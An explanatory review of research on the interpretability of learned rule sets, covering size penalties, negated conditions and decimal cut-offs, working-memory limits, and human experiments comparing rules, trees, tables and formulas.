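# Why people find learned rule sets hard to understand: size, negation and numerical cut-offs

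## Learned rule sets and how their difficulty is measured

A learned rule set is a model that sorts cases into classes (a classifier) using only if-then rules that an algorithm has found in data. Researchers recommend such models for medicine, finance and other fields where somebody has to answer for a decision, because a doctor or loan officer can read every step that leads to it. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, count them among models that are interpretable by design, but add that rule models become less clear as the number of rules grows.

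Rule sets can be hard to understand because of their conditions as well as their size. A condition may contain the word "not", or it may compare a measurement with a cut-off such as 29.85, a number few readers will have seen before. Researchers have often studied size, but they have studied negation mostly outside machine learning and have hardly studied exact cut-offs on their own.

### Rules, lists and defaults

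A condition is one test on one feature, such as "age over 50". A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and attaches a conclusion. The following rule set, invented for illustration, sorts patients into high and low risk (BMI is body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height):

- R1: if glucose is over 154.5 and BMI is over 29.85, then high risk.
- R2: if glucose is over 127.5 and age is over 28.5 and the patient is not physically active, then high risk.
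- R3: if BMI is over 41.2 and the patient is not under treatment, then high risk.
- Otherwise: low risk.

The model has 3 rules and 7 conditions. Two conditions are written as negations and the other five contain cut-offs, so none is a plain condition such as "smoker is yes".

The last line is the default, the conclusion for every case that no rule fits. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, define a decision set, another name for a rule set, as a collection of rules plus a default class. The order of the rules does not matter, and a person can read each one alone. In a rule list (or decision list), the reader goes through the rules in order, as "if, else if, else", and the first one that matches gives the conclusion. Each rule after the first therefore carries an implied negation, because it applies only when the earlier rules do not match.

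For the three rules above, the two readings give the same answers because every rule leads to "high risk". They can give different answers when the rules have different conclusions. Suppose a fourth rule sent everyone under 30 to low risk. A patient of 29 with a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 would then match two rules with different conclusions. In a list, the earlier rule applies, but a set needs another way to choose. Guidotti and colleagues describe the usual method, a vote in which the majority class among the matching rules wins.

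### How an algorithm arrives at such rules

Many rule learners, including the older programs RIPPER and CN2, use sequential covering. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) describes how the learner builds one rule from the training cases, removes the cases that the rule covers, and builds the next rule from those that remain. R2 could end up with a lower glucose cut-off than R1 because the learner fitted it to patients whom R1 had not covered.

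Within one rule, the search is usually greedy, adding whichever condition helps most at each step without revisiting earlier choices. In an invented example for R2, 100 of the remaining patients have a glucose over 127.5; 60 of them fell ill and 40 stayed well. Adding "age over 28.5" leaves 55 who fell ill and 22 who stayed well. Adding "not physically active" leaves 45 who fell ill and 8 who stayed well. This third condition removes ten correct cases and fourteen false alarms, so a learner that counts errors keeps it, without accounting for the effort of reading a third condition or a "not".

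*Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) describes a covering learner that accepts a finished rule only if the rule catches more positive than negative cases among those still uncovered. In 50 of 440 runs, no rule met this condition, and the resulting model contained only the default.

Other learners, such as CORELS, search more thoroughly and find rule lists that are certifiably optimal by their own score. The gain over greedy search is often small, however. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) cites earlier work on decision trees in which researchers computed the true optimum and found that greedy methods had often reached it or come close. Awkward conditions are thus not just a by-product of crude search, and a better search for the same score would not in itself remove them.

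Negation enters rule sets through the way the data are coded. Most rule learners work on yes/no columns, so a feature with several categories has to become one column per category. *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (2018) also adds the opposite of each column, so the learner can choose "colour is not blue" as readily as "colour is blue". According to *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021), most other rule-learning methods need both versions, while its own encoding supplies only the positive ones. A feature with two values needs no extra column, since "not physically active" is the answer "no". The toy rule set in *An Incremental MaxSAT-based Model to Learn Interpretable and Balanced Classification Rules* (2024) includes a negation of this kind, selecting anyone who is a man, or who smokes and does not hike.

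Negation can also make a model shorter. If a feature has four categories and three of them indicate high risk, a learner that joins conditions only with "and" needs three rules to cover them. With negation, a single condition that excludes the fourth category covers all three.

The odd decimals arise because these methods place cut-offs midway between neighbouring values in the training data. Suppose that two patients have BMIs of 29.8 and 29.9 and nobody in the data falls between them. Every cut-off inside that gap sorts the training cases identically, so *Quant-BnB* (2022), a method for finding optimal decision trees, takes the midpoint, 29.85. Ordinary decision trees do the same, according to *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025), and *ArborEnum* (2026) still uses midpoints. An age cut-off of 28.5 comes from one patient aged 28 and another aged 29. A glucose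 cut-off of 154.5 could come from values of 154 and 155 or from 150 and 159, and readers can't tell which from the cut-off alone. In the second case, any cut-off within that nine-unit range would have worked as well on the training data.

Some learners instead use quantiles, which are values that divide the cases into groups of equal size. This limits the number of possible cut-offs, but they still may not be round or medically familiar.

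### The penalty on size

To keep models readable, many learners trade accuracy against size. The usual score, which the learner tries to make as low as possible, is

score = error + λ × (number of conditions)

where λ is a weight that the user sets. With λ at 0.01 and error as a proportion of cases, the seven conditions of the example add 0.07. Dropping "not physically active" from R2 would save 0.01, so the condition stays only if its removal would raise the error by more than one percentage point.

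The formula varies between papers. *IMLI* (2020) applies the weight to the errors instead of the size, so a high λ has the opposite effect. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) has no penalty and instead limits the length of each rule and the total number of conditions. Papers also measure size differently, so the sizes they report may not be comparable. The penalty in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) depends on the number of rules, which gives the example model a size of 3. Chiu counts conditions and would get 7. Ordyniak and colleagues add one for the default and would get 8, while *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* adds the number of rules to the number of conditions and would get 10.

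These measures all give the same weight to a plain condition, a negated condition and a condition with a cut-off. Replacing "not physically active" with "smoker" would leave the penalty unchanged, and so would rounding 29.85 to 30. The penalty also doesn't reflect that the example tests glucose against two different numbers and BMI against two more. Some learners also use other properties, such as how far the rules overlap, but size is the standard one.

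*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* gives two reasons for preferring shorter rule sets: they are easier to interpret, and they are less prone to overfitting, that is, to fitting accidents of the training data. Reducing overfitting would justify a penalty on size even if readers gained nothing from it. For a long time, there was little evidence that shorter rule sets are easier to interpret. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) recall Michael Pazzani's objection in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only thing that matters.

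Small size cannot be the only goal. *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020) warns that if size is weighted too heavily, the best-scoring model may be empty. An empty model is easy to follow, but it gives everyone the same answer, so few people would accept it as an explanation.

### What researchers measure

The empty model shows why "easy to understand" needs to be split into separate properties. Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish three. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, more justifiable if it conflicts less with what the user already knows, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. They illustrate plausibility with learned rules about the quality of life in cities. Although anybody can apply either rule, people gave high ratings to one that pointed to hosts of the Summer Olympics and low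 ratings to one that required at least one record made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations.

Researchers can test how comprehensible a rule set is, and they often use the same three tasks. An example patient is 45, has a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 31, and is neither physically active nor under treatment.

- In forward simulation, a person gets the rules and the case and works out the output. R1 fails on glucose, R2 holds on all three conditions, and the answer is high risk.
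- In a verification task, the person also gets a proposed answer and says whether it follows from the rules. To confirm "high risk" it is enough to find one rule that fits. To confirm "low risk" one has to see all three fail.
- In a counterfactual task, something about the case changes. If the patient took up exercise, R2 would fail, R1 and R3 would still not apply, and the output would become low risk.

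A counterfactual task can instead require people to search for a change that would alter the output. For this patient, either exercise or a fall in glucose to 127 would do so. In larger models, this search can be difficult even for a computer. Ordyniak and colleagues studied models whose rules are all open to inspection, and report that most of the explanation problems they considered, including this one, are NP-hard in general. This means that no known method solves all of them quickly as models grow.

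In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used all three tasks in experiments at Harvard with handmade rules. They recorded response time, accuracy and a rating from 1 (very easy to use) to 5 (very hard to use), which participants gave before they learned whether their answer was right. Each measure can mislead. When a model has only two outputs, guessing gets about half the answers right, so accuracy can seem acceptable even when understanding is poor. Participants may answer quickly because the rules are clear or because they are careless. The rating measures how hard the task felt, which may not match how well participants did it.

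Plausibility has no correct answer to score, so researchers show people rules and ask which ones they find convincing. Many studies also measure trust by asking about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes the question "Do you trust the AI assistance?" among those it collects, but it also lists a study that inferred trust from behaviour and tracked how it changed with the system's errors. The behavioural approach is closer to what a hospital needs to know. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes the aim as calibration, meaning that people should rely on a model when it is right and hold back when it is wrong. A rule set that people trust when it is wrong fails that standard, even if it scores well on a trust questionnaire.

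These measures do not always agree. The same overview cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, usability, understanding and task performance. The survey attributes this mainly to differences in method. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) considers tests of users' understanding less subjective than users' own reports, and easier to compare between studies. Task performance is more informative than ratings when somebody must check a rule set before using it, but ratings are better for judging whether anyone would adopt the model.

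### The limits of working memory

Research on memory gives a reason to expect that rules become harder to understand as conditions accumulate. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) reviewed experiments in which people repeated lists they had just heard, and found that they could recall about seven items. The limit depended much more on the number of items than on the information in them. People recalled about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words, although a word carries roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit.

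Miller called such units chunks, meaning groups of elements that a person holds in memory as one thing. Larger chunks let people remember more. One experimenter, Sidney Smith, practised renaming short runs of binary digits as single numbers, and could eventually repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in several kinds of experiment by coincidence, though designers have since treated it as a law.

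Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued for a lower figure of three to five chunks, about four on average, when an experiment keeps people from grouping the items. As an example of grouping, he gives the string "fbicbsibmirs", whose twelve letters become four chunks for anyone who spots FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, still use a working figure of three or four. They argue that research has paid too little attention to whether the number of items and the number of groups each limit recall. In a rule set, the items are conditions, which are grouped into rules.

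The memory experiments give good grounds to expect that longer rules and more rules will slow people down, but they do not show at what length, and they do not establish a limit of four conditions per rule. Cowan explicitly excludes tasks in which the material stays in view, as a printed rule set does. He also excludes tasks in which people must store the intermediate results of their own reasoning, as readers of rules do when they keep track that R1 has failed, two parts of R2 hold, and the third is still undecided.

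### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Answering that question requires experiments on readers, and few exist. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase that suggested a test on people, such as "user evaluation". Three raters scored each one and found that 128 contained a human evaluation, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers make up 0.7% of the 18,254.

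That percentage is probably too low, because the search would miss an experiment if the paper's title and abstract used none of the expected phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. That is likely the fairer estimate for prominent work.

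The existing tests vary a good deal in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and several relied on two or three specialists. In many papers, the evaluation was only a yes-or-no question about whether people found the method explainable. For the papers that tested nobody, one reason the raters noted was the claim that the method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment. That argument is easier to make for rule learners than for most other methods, because their models are already readable sentences.

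## Experiments on the number and length of rules

The Harvard group whose three tasks appear above is one of the few teams to have tested rule sets of different sizes on readers. Its 2019 paper, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues), describes six experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. The group recruited 150 people for each experiment, 900 in all, and paid them $3 each for about 19 minutes of work. Its technical report on the experiments gives the exact statistics.

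### Aliens, recipes and medicines

The team wrote rules about imaginary aliens so that participants would not answer from their own knowledge. In the recipe setting, the rules described what an alien likes to eat in various circumstances, and in the clinical setting they described which drugs suit its symptoms. One rule in the technical report gives an alien dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm. An on-screen list showed which foods counted as dairy, vegetables and so on. Each question was about a different alien and gave three facts about it, all of which participants needed to work out the answer.

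In the forward simulation task, participants chose a food that would satisfy the alien. In the verification task, they said whether a suggested meal would satisfy it. In the counterfactual task, they said whether a change, such as "hoarse" becoming "anxious", would alter whether the meal satisfied the alien.

The team varied four things:

- the number of rules (2, 5 or 10);
- the number of terms in each conclusion (2 or 5), such as the food groups in "dairy or vegetables";
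- the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5), each of which either had a name or appeared written out in full inside the rules;
- the number of times that the facts of the case appeared in the rules (2, 3, 4 or 5).

One experiment covered rules and terms together, another covered concepts and another repetition. The team ran each of them in both settings.

These rules differ from the medical ones in the first section. Many contain "or", so one printed rule is really two rules with the same conclusion. The conclusions also have several terms, whereas a classifier's rule ends in a single class. Lage and colleagues lengthened the conclusions because readers could skim the conditions for words that matched the case, but had to work through the whole conclusion. The experiment therefore did not measure the effect of the number of conditions, which many learners penalise, and we cannot use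 it to estimate how much harder the third condition makes R2 to understand.

### Seconds per rule, term and concept

Lage and colleagues fitted a regression to the response times to estimate how many seconds longer participants took for each addition. They used only correct answers and measured each time relative to the participant's own average, so that differences between fast and slow readers would not obscure the result. The last column below shows the extra time per step multiplied by the number of steps.

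| Addition | Clinical setting | Recipe setting | Cost over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1.17 s | 1.01 s | 8 to 9 s (from 2 to 10 rules) |
| One term in each conclusion | 2.35 s | 1.57 s | 5 to 7 s (from 2 to 5 terms) |
| One new concept | 6.04 s | 5.88 s | about 24 s (from 1 to 5 concepts) |
| One repetition | 1.90 s | 0.88 s | 3 to 6 s (from 2 to 5), not significant |

Going from two rules to ten added less than ten seconds to the time people took to use a model. The kind of question mattered more. In the experiment on size, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation.

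It makes sense that each extra rule adds little difficulty, because readers can skip any rule that does not fit the case. But the experiment's design may also have made extra rules unusually easy to handle. According to the technical report, each of the three facts appeared three times in every rule set, so there were nine mentions whether the set had two rules or ten. A longer set therefore gave participants more text to scan but no more matches to check. In a learned rule set, however, additional rules often test the same features again, as R1 and R2 both test glucose. The regression also fits a straight line to only three sizes, so it is a poor guide to a model with 50 rules.

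Participants' difficulty ratings followed the same pattern as their response times. Each added rule raised the rating by 0.05 on the five-point scale, and each added term raised it by 0.12. These effects were statistically significant in both settings. Lage and colleagues warn that ratings may have matched response times because of the website, where people who finish sooner earn more per hour and may dislike whatever slows them down. People who judge rules without having to apply them sometimes prefer longer ones.

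### A contradiction between text and table

Both versions of the paper state that the number of rules and the number of terms had a significant effect on response time only in the recipe setting, but their own table contradicts this. The technical report gives p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce an effect at least this large. For the number of rules, the p-value is 0.000014 in the clinical setting and 0.0032 in the recipe setting. For the number of terms, the values are 0.000074 and 0.038. The clinical values are smaller in both cases, so the clinical results pass any significance threshold that the recipe results pass.

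To correct for the number of tests, the paper divides the usual significance limit of 0.05 by that number. Its tables contain 66 tests, which gives a limit of about 0.00076. Both clinical results fall below this limit, but neither recipe result does. The limit also gives the same count of significant effects as the paper's text, 21, so it is very probably the one the paper used.

Three other sentences reverse the settings in the same way. For example, in the text, counterfactual questions were significantly slower than simulation everywhere except in the recipe experiment on concepts, while in the table the exception is the clinical one. Somebody apparently swapped the two labels, either throughout the text or in the tables, and the papers do not show which. The effect sizes are the same either way. After correction, however, the effect of size on time is secure in only one of the two settings,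 so the study is not reliable evidence that size matters more for recipes than for medicine, or the reverse.

### The pilot of 2018

The same group had published a simpler version of the study a year earlier, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). They recruited 100 people for each of six experiments and used only the verification task. Each added rule increased response time by 3.3 seconds in the clinical setting and 3.8 seconds in the recipe setting, about three times the increase found in 2019. At that rate, going from two rules to ten would add 26 to 30 seconds.

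The pilot also found two effects that the later study did not. Accuracy fell slightly as the number of rules grew, and the drop was significant in the clinical setting. Each repetition added a little over two seconds, which was significant in the recipe setting. The effect of repetition matters for the design of rule learners because some penalise overlap between rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers should worry less about overlap and more about length and new concepts. These priorities are reasonable, since repetition had a smaller effect than added rules or new concepts in both studies, but the evidence does not show that repetition has no effect.

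Neither paper explains why each extra rule added so much less time in the later study. One likely reason is that the later study kept a more select group of readers. Both studies dropped people who failed the practice questions, but Narayanan and colleagues kept 452 of 600 recruits (75%), while the 2019 analysis kept 367 of 900 (41%). The later participants also had to master three tasks in practice, and they worked with different rule sets. Both studies found that people take longer with more rules, but they don't establish a fixed amount of added time per rule.

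### Why named concepts slowed readers down

Lage and colleagues found that naming a recurring group of conditions slowed participants down, although they had expected it to save time. In an example from the pilot, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy", and a later rule can use "windy" in place of the longer phrase. In 2019, participants were about 13 seconds faster in the clinical setting, and 8 seconds faster in the recipe setting, when the rules used the full phrase instead of a name. The pilot had found a similar gap of 12 to 15 seconds.

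Part of the delay comes from the extra lines. Every rule set in the 2019 experiment on concepts had four rules, and the named version added a line to define each of its one, three or five concepts, or three lines on average. At the 2019 rate of about a second per line, these lines explain roughly three of the 8 to 13 seconds of delay. At the pilot's higher rate per line, they would explain most of the delay in the pilot.

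Lage and colleagues suggest that the rest of the slowdown may have occurred because the definitions made the rule set harder to scan, or because people find it easier to answer a question from one long line than from two short ones. Research on memory suggests another reason. People can treat "FBI" as a single chunk because they already know it, but participants had to learn that a coughing alien is "windy". Each name also appeared only twice, so they had little chance to benefit from learning it. Lage and colleagues recommend further tests with familiar names and with names that recur more often, and they cite an earlier experiment in which recognisable concepts sometimes did save time.

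The number of concepts had a large effect even when the concepts had no names. According to the technical report, this was because participants needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip many of the rules in a ten-rule set. The six seconds per concept may therefore reflect the number of reasoning steps as much as the novelty of the concept.

### Why accuracy hardly moved

None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. The authors told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe that people responded to harder rule sets by taking more time. The practice questions had also screened out many people who would have made mistakes.

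The result therefore applies to careful readers with no deadline. In early trials with a time limit, accuracy was much lower because participants guessed rather than leave a question unanswered. Eight more rules added nine seconds, and a doctor with only half a minute could make errors instead of taking that extra time.

The task did affect accuracy. In the experiment on size, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds in forward simulation. At those odds, someone who got 90% of the simulations right would get only 62% to 69% of the counterfactual questions right, which is not far above chance. Counterfactual questions are the ones that matter to a patient who wants to know what would lower their risk, or to an auditor checking whether a decision would change with the applicant's sex.

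### Which readers and which rules

The 2019 analysis left out 533 recruits. All but six of them had failed to answer all three questions correctly in either of two practice rounds; the other six passed but took more than five minutes over a single question. Lage and colleagues attribute the practice failures partly to people rushing through for the payment. They also concede that the models were hard for laypeople, because such models are designed for expert users. The effects in the table were therefore measured on people who could already handle simple logic, and they probably underestimate the effects on everyone else.

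Experts might do better or worse. A cardiologist would recognise the features and could group them, but might also resist a rule that conflicts with experience. The experiment used aliens to rule out both effects. This keeps the comparison clean but limits its use, because no participant could notice that a rule was medically wrong.

The team made one rule set for each combination of levels and reused it with shuffled words for the three tasks. The result on size in each setting therefore comes from six rule sets. If the ten-rule sets happened to be awkward or easy for reasons other than size, recruiting more participants would not have revealed it.

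The conditions were also very simple. In the published examples, an alien is calm, nodding or coughing, and no condition contains "not" or a number. By contrast, every condition in the medical rule set of the first section contains "not", a number or both. A reader who takes one second to pass over "rainy and grumpy" may well need longer for "BMI is over 41.2 and the patient is not under treatment", but we can't estimate how much longer from these experiments.

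### Concepts learned from examples

Lage and colleagues expected size to matter partly because of an older result from psychology. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) asked what makes some categories harder to learn than others. His participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the size and shading of the nuclei. For 10 to 20 seconds, the screen showed every possible amoeba, sorted into members and non-members of a species. Participants then classified the amoebas one at a time from memory.

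Feldman measured the complexity of a category by the length of the shortest logical formula that describes it, counting one for each mention of a feature. "Large and dark, or large and light" mentions four features but means the same as "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and dark, or small and light" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. Across 41 types of category, participants made more mistakes as complexity rose. Complexity and whether the category had fewer or more members than non-members together explained about half of the variation in performance.

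His measure also accounts for a result that nobody had been able to explain simply. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied six types of category, each with three features and four members, and found a stable order of difficulty. From the easiest type to the hardest, the shortest formulas have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. People find the three types with a length of 6 about equally hard.

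Greater complexity lowered accuracy in Feldman's experiment, while in the alien experiments it mostly slowed participants down. The most likely explanation is that Feldman's participants had to remember what they had learned, whereas the rules in the alien experiments stayed on the screen. Someone who looks up a printed rule set for each patient is in the same position as the participants in the alien experiments, while a doctor who wants to remember roughly what the model does is closer to Feldman's participants.

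Feldman's result supports a penalty on the size of a rule set only indirectly, because it concerns the category and not the wording of the rules. A learner might print two rules, one for large dark amoebas and one for large light ones. A reader has to read four conditions, but Feldman's measure gives the category a complexity of 1 because the two rules together reduce to "large". The measure also gives a negated feature the same weight as a positive one. This did not matter for his drawings, where "not large" meant "small", but it leaves open whether a written "not" is harder to read. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important within its restricted domain and asked how far it would generalise to other kinds of concepts.

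### House prices and unnoticed mistakes

All these experiments measure whether people can follow or learn a set of rules, but someone who has to approve a model also needs to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested both abilities in four experiments with 3,800 people. They used formulas for the prices of New York flats instead of rules, but varied size in a comparable way. One model used two features and the other eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw the same flats, with all eight features listed, and the two models gave the same rounded price for nearly all of them.

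The smaller model was simple enough for mental arithmetic:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict. According to the version published in 2021, those who saw the short formula were wrong by $132,000 on average, for flats that cost about $1.2 million. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were wrong by $261,000, which was worse than the groups who saw no formula, whose errors were $206,000 and $239,000. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same pattern. The evidence that small models make forward simulation easier therefore extends beyond rules, and showing people a long formula may help them less than showing them none.

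The results were different when participants had to notice a model's mistakes. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The small model prices it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a flat this small. Reading the formula is enough to see why the price is too high, yet participants who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not. The researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features here, so a shorter model did not solve the problem.

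Lage and colleagues suggest that later studies could save money by testing forward simulation alone, because concepts, size and repetition ranked in the same order in all their tasks. But participants can answer all three alien questions from the rules on the screen. To notice that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is odd, people need knowledge that the model lacks, and they have to look at the flat as well as the formula. The people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at simulation but no better at catching this error. A rule set that does well in forward simulation could therefore still fail to help people check a model for errors.

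Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted participants from the flat. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, which used only the two-feature model, some participants saw a message that the flat was unusual. Without the message, participants valued the flat at $1.43 million on average if they saw the formula and $1.32 million if they did not. With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

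## The same rules as text, tree or table

People who apply a rule set to a single case rarely need all of it. Suppose a reader works through the three medical rules of the first section from top to bottom, leaves a rule as soon as one condition fails, and stops at the first rule that fits. The example patient, aged 45 with a glucose of 140, fails the first condition of R1 and meets all three of R2, so the reader makes four comparisons. A patient with a glucose of 160 and a BMI of 35 meets both conditions of R1, so the reader makes only two. The longest route takes six of the seven comparisons in the rule set.

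The size of a model therefore differs from the work of answering one question about it. Fürnkranz and colleagues make a similar distinction between the whole rule set, which they call a global model, and the one rule that fires for a case, which they call a local explanation. A rule set could be too long to take in and still give short local explanations. Researchers can test whether the model's size or the work a question takes slows readers down by keeping the rules the same and changing the question or the layout.

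### Four formats compared

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Support Systems*, compared four formats. The first was plain rules, like R1. The second was the binary decision tree, in which the reader answers one yes/no test at a time and follows the matching branch until a leaf gives the conclusion. The third was the decision table, which listed combinations of feature values so that every case fitted exactly one. The fourth was oblique rules, which test a weighted sum of features, as in this invented example: if 0.6 × glucose + 2 × BMI is over 150, then high risk. For the example patient, whose BMI is 31, the sum is 146, so the rule does not apply, but the reader has to multiply and add to find that out.

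The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that the students answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. Logical questions, such as checking a statement, were considerably harder than classifying a case.

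The loss of accuracy contrasts with the alien experiments of 2019, in which larger rule sets slowed people down but did not significantly increase errors. The tasks may explain part of the difference, because people can ignore most of a model when classifying a case but can't safely ignore any part of either model when deciding whether two are equivalent.

Other experiments did not find tables best, and *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents a visual display for rule lists, notes that there is no consensus. In *Visualizing Rule Sets*, Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) cite a 1992 study in which trees supported decisions better than tables, and a 1986 study in which structured if-then-else text beat both trees and tables when people had to identify the conditions for an action. Huysmans and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that each format suits a different task.

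Changing the format can also change the apparent size of a model. One tree that gives the same answers as the three medical rules begins with "glucose over 127.5?" and has 13 tests and 14 leaves. R3's two tests, on BMI and treatment, appear in three branches because the tree has to repeat them wherever the earlier tests have not determined the answer. The tree therefore has nearly twice as many tests as the text has conditions, which is seven. The example patient still reaches a leaf after four tests, as many as before, and a patient with a glucose of 120 and a BMI of 28 needs only two.

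### Animals and the depth of a question

*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), a later survey by the same Slovenian and Croatian team, separates size from path most clearly. The team asked 69 researchers, staff and students up to 98 questions about trees that sort animals into mammals, birds, fish and so on. The 52 people who finished were 26 students, 19 experts in data mining and 7 other computing specialists. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, and most tests in them were simple, such as whether the animal has feathers.

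Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

| Task | What people did | Average time | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class of a given animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Said which features would have to change, or stay the same, for the animal to fall into another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked a statement about animals against the tree | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
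| Discover | Found the unusual property of a few members of a class, such as birds that do not fly | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Piltaver and colleagues also recorded question depth, the number of tests on the way to the deepest leaf a person needs to answer the question. They increased it step by step while holding the number of leaves and the number of branches per test fixed. In the classification task, people took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question as significantly harder in 16. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but not when the answer lay near the top of the tree, and the statistical evidence was generally weaker than for depth. More branches per test had a similarly limited effect.

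In the validate and discover tasks, the effect of leaf count came closer to that of question depth. Piltaver and colleagues attribute this to people having to examine more of the tree. People made by far the most errors in the discover task, even though the trees were small and everyone knew something about animals.

In the explain task, people had to click once for each test on the path, so part of the extra time on deeper questions was spent clicking. Classification needed one click at any depth, so its times are better evidence of the effect of depth. Nearly everyone classified correctly, and depth had no effect on their accuracy. In the other three tasks, accuracy fell with depth, but not significantly.

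The survey also asked people to rate the difficulty of whole trees, without any particular question in mind. Their ratings depended mainly on size. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, compared with 0.57 for the depth of the tree and 0.17 for the number of branches per test. With only 11 trees these figures are rough, but they differ clearly from the results of the timed tasks, where people's speed depended mostly on how far down the tree they had to go.

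Since a plain count of leaves takes no account of where the cases end up, Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that does:

score = sum over all leaves of (weight of the leaf × depth of the leaf)

If each leaf is weighted by its share of cases, the score is the average number of tests per case. For example, if 70% of patients reach a leaf of the 14-leaf medical tree after two tests and the rest after five, the average is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 tests. This fairly describes the daily work of a nurse who uses the tree. With equal weights, the score had a correlation of 0.74 with the ratings. A second measure, which adds up the branches at each test on the path, reached 0.90, or 0.94 when weighted by cases. Counting leaves predicted the ratings better than either measure. Both can still be used to reward a learner for putting common cases near the top, as the team recommends. That saves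 the nurse time but doesn't reduce the amount of reading for someone who has to read the whole tree.

Layout affected people's preferences about as much as size did. When people compared two trees side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a drawn tree with colours and pie charts to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points on average, and a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92. But each figure comes from a single question, and people had worked with the drawn style throughout the survey, so they probably liked it more than a newcomer would.

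The experts did no better than the students at validating statements, but they were right more often in the explain task (96% against 83%) and the discover task (89% against 64%). Their expertise was in data mining, not zoology, so a doctor who knows the disease but has never worked with a tree may perform more like the students on broad questions.

### Counting the steps

If the length of the path matters most, counting the operations a computer performs on a case should predict how hard the case is. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,000 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They counted the operations each model performs on a given case. In a tree, every test adds three operations, because the program fetches a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf,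 and takes a branch. In their example, a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. Both figures equal 3 × depth + 2, so for trees the count is another way of measuring the path and excludes branches the case never visits.

Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The data were artificial, with features called "a", "b" and so on. Participants worked out the output for one case, then gave the new output after a small change to one feature. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had made a full effort.

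| Model | First case correct | Changed case correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get half of the single answers and a quarter of the pairs right, so people still made many mistakes even with the trees. The result for logistic regression is also relevant to oblique rules, because both require people to compute a weighted sum before they can make any comparison.

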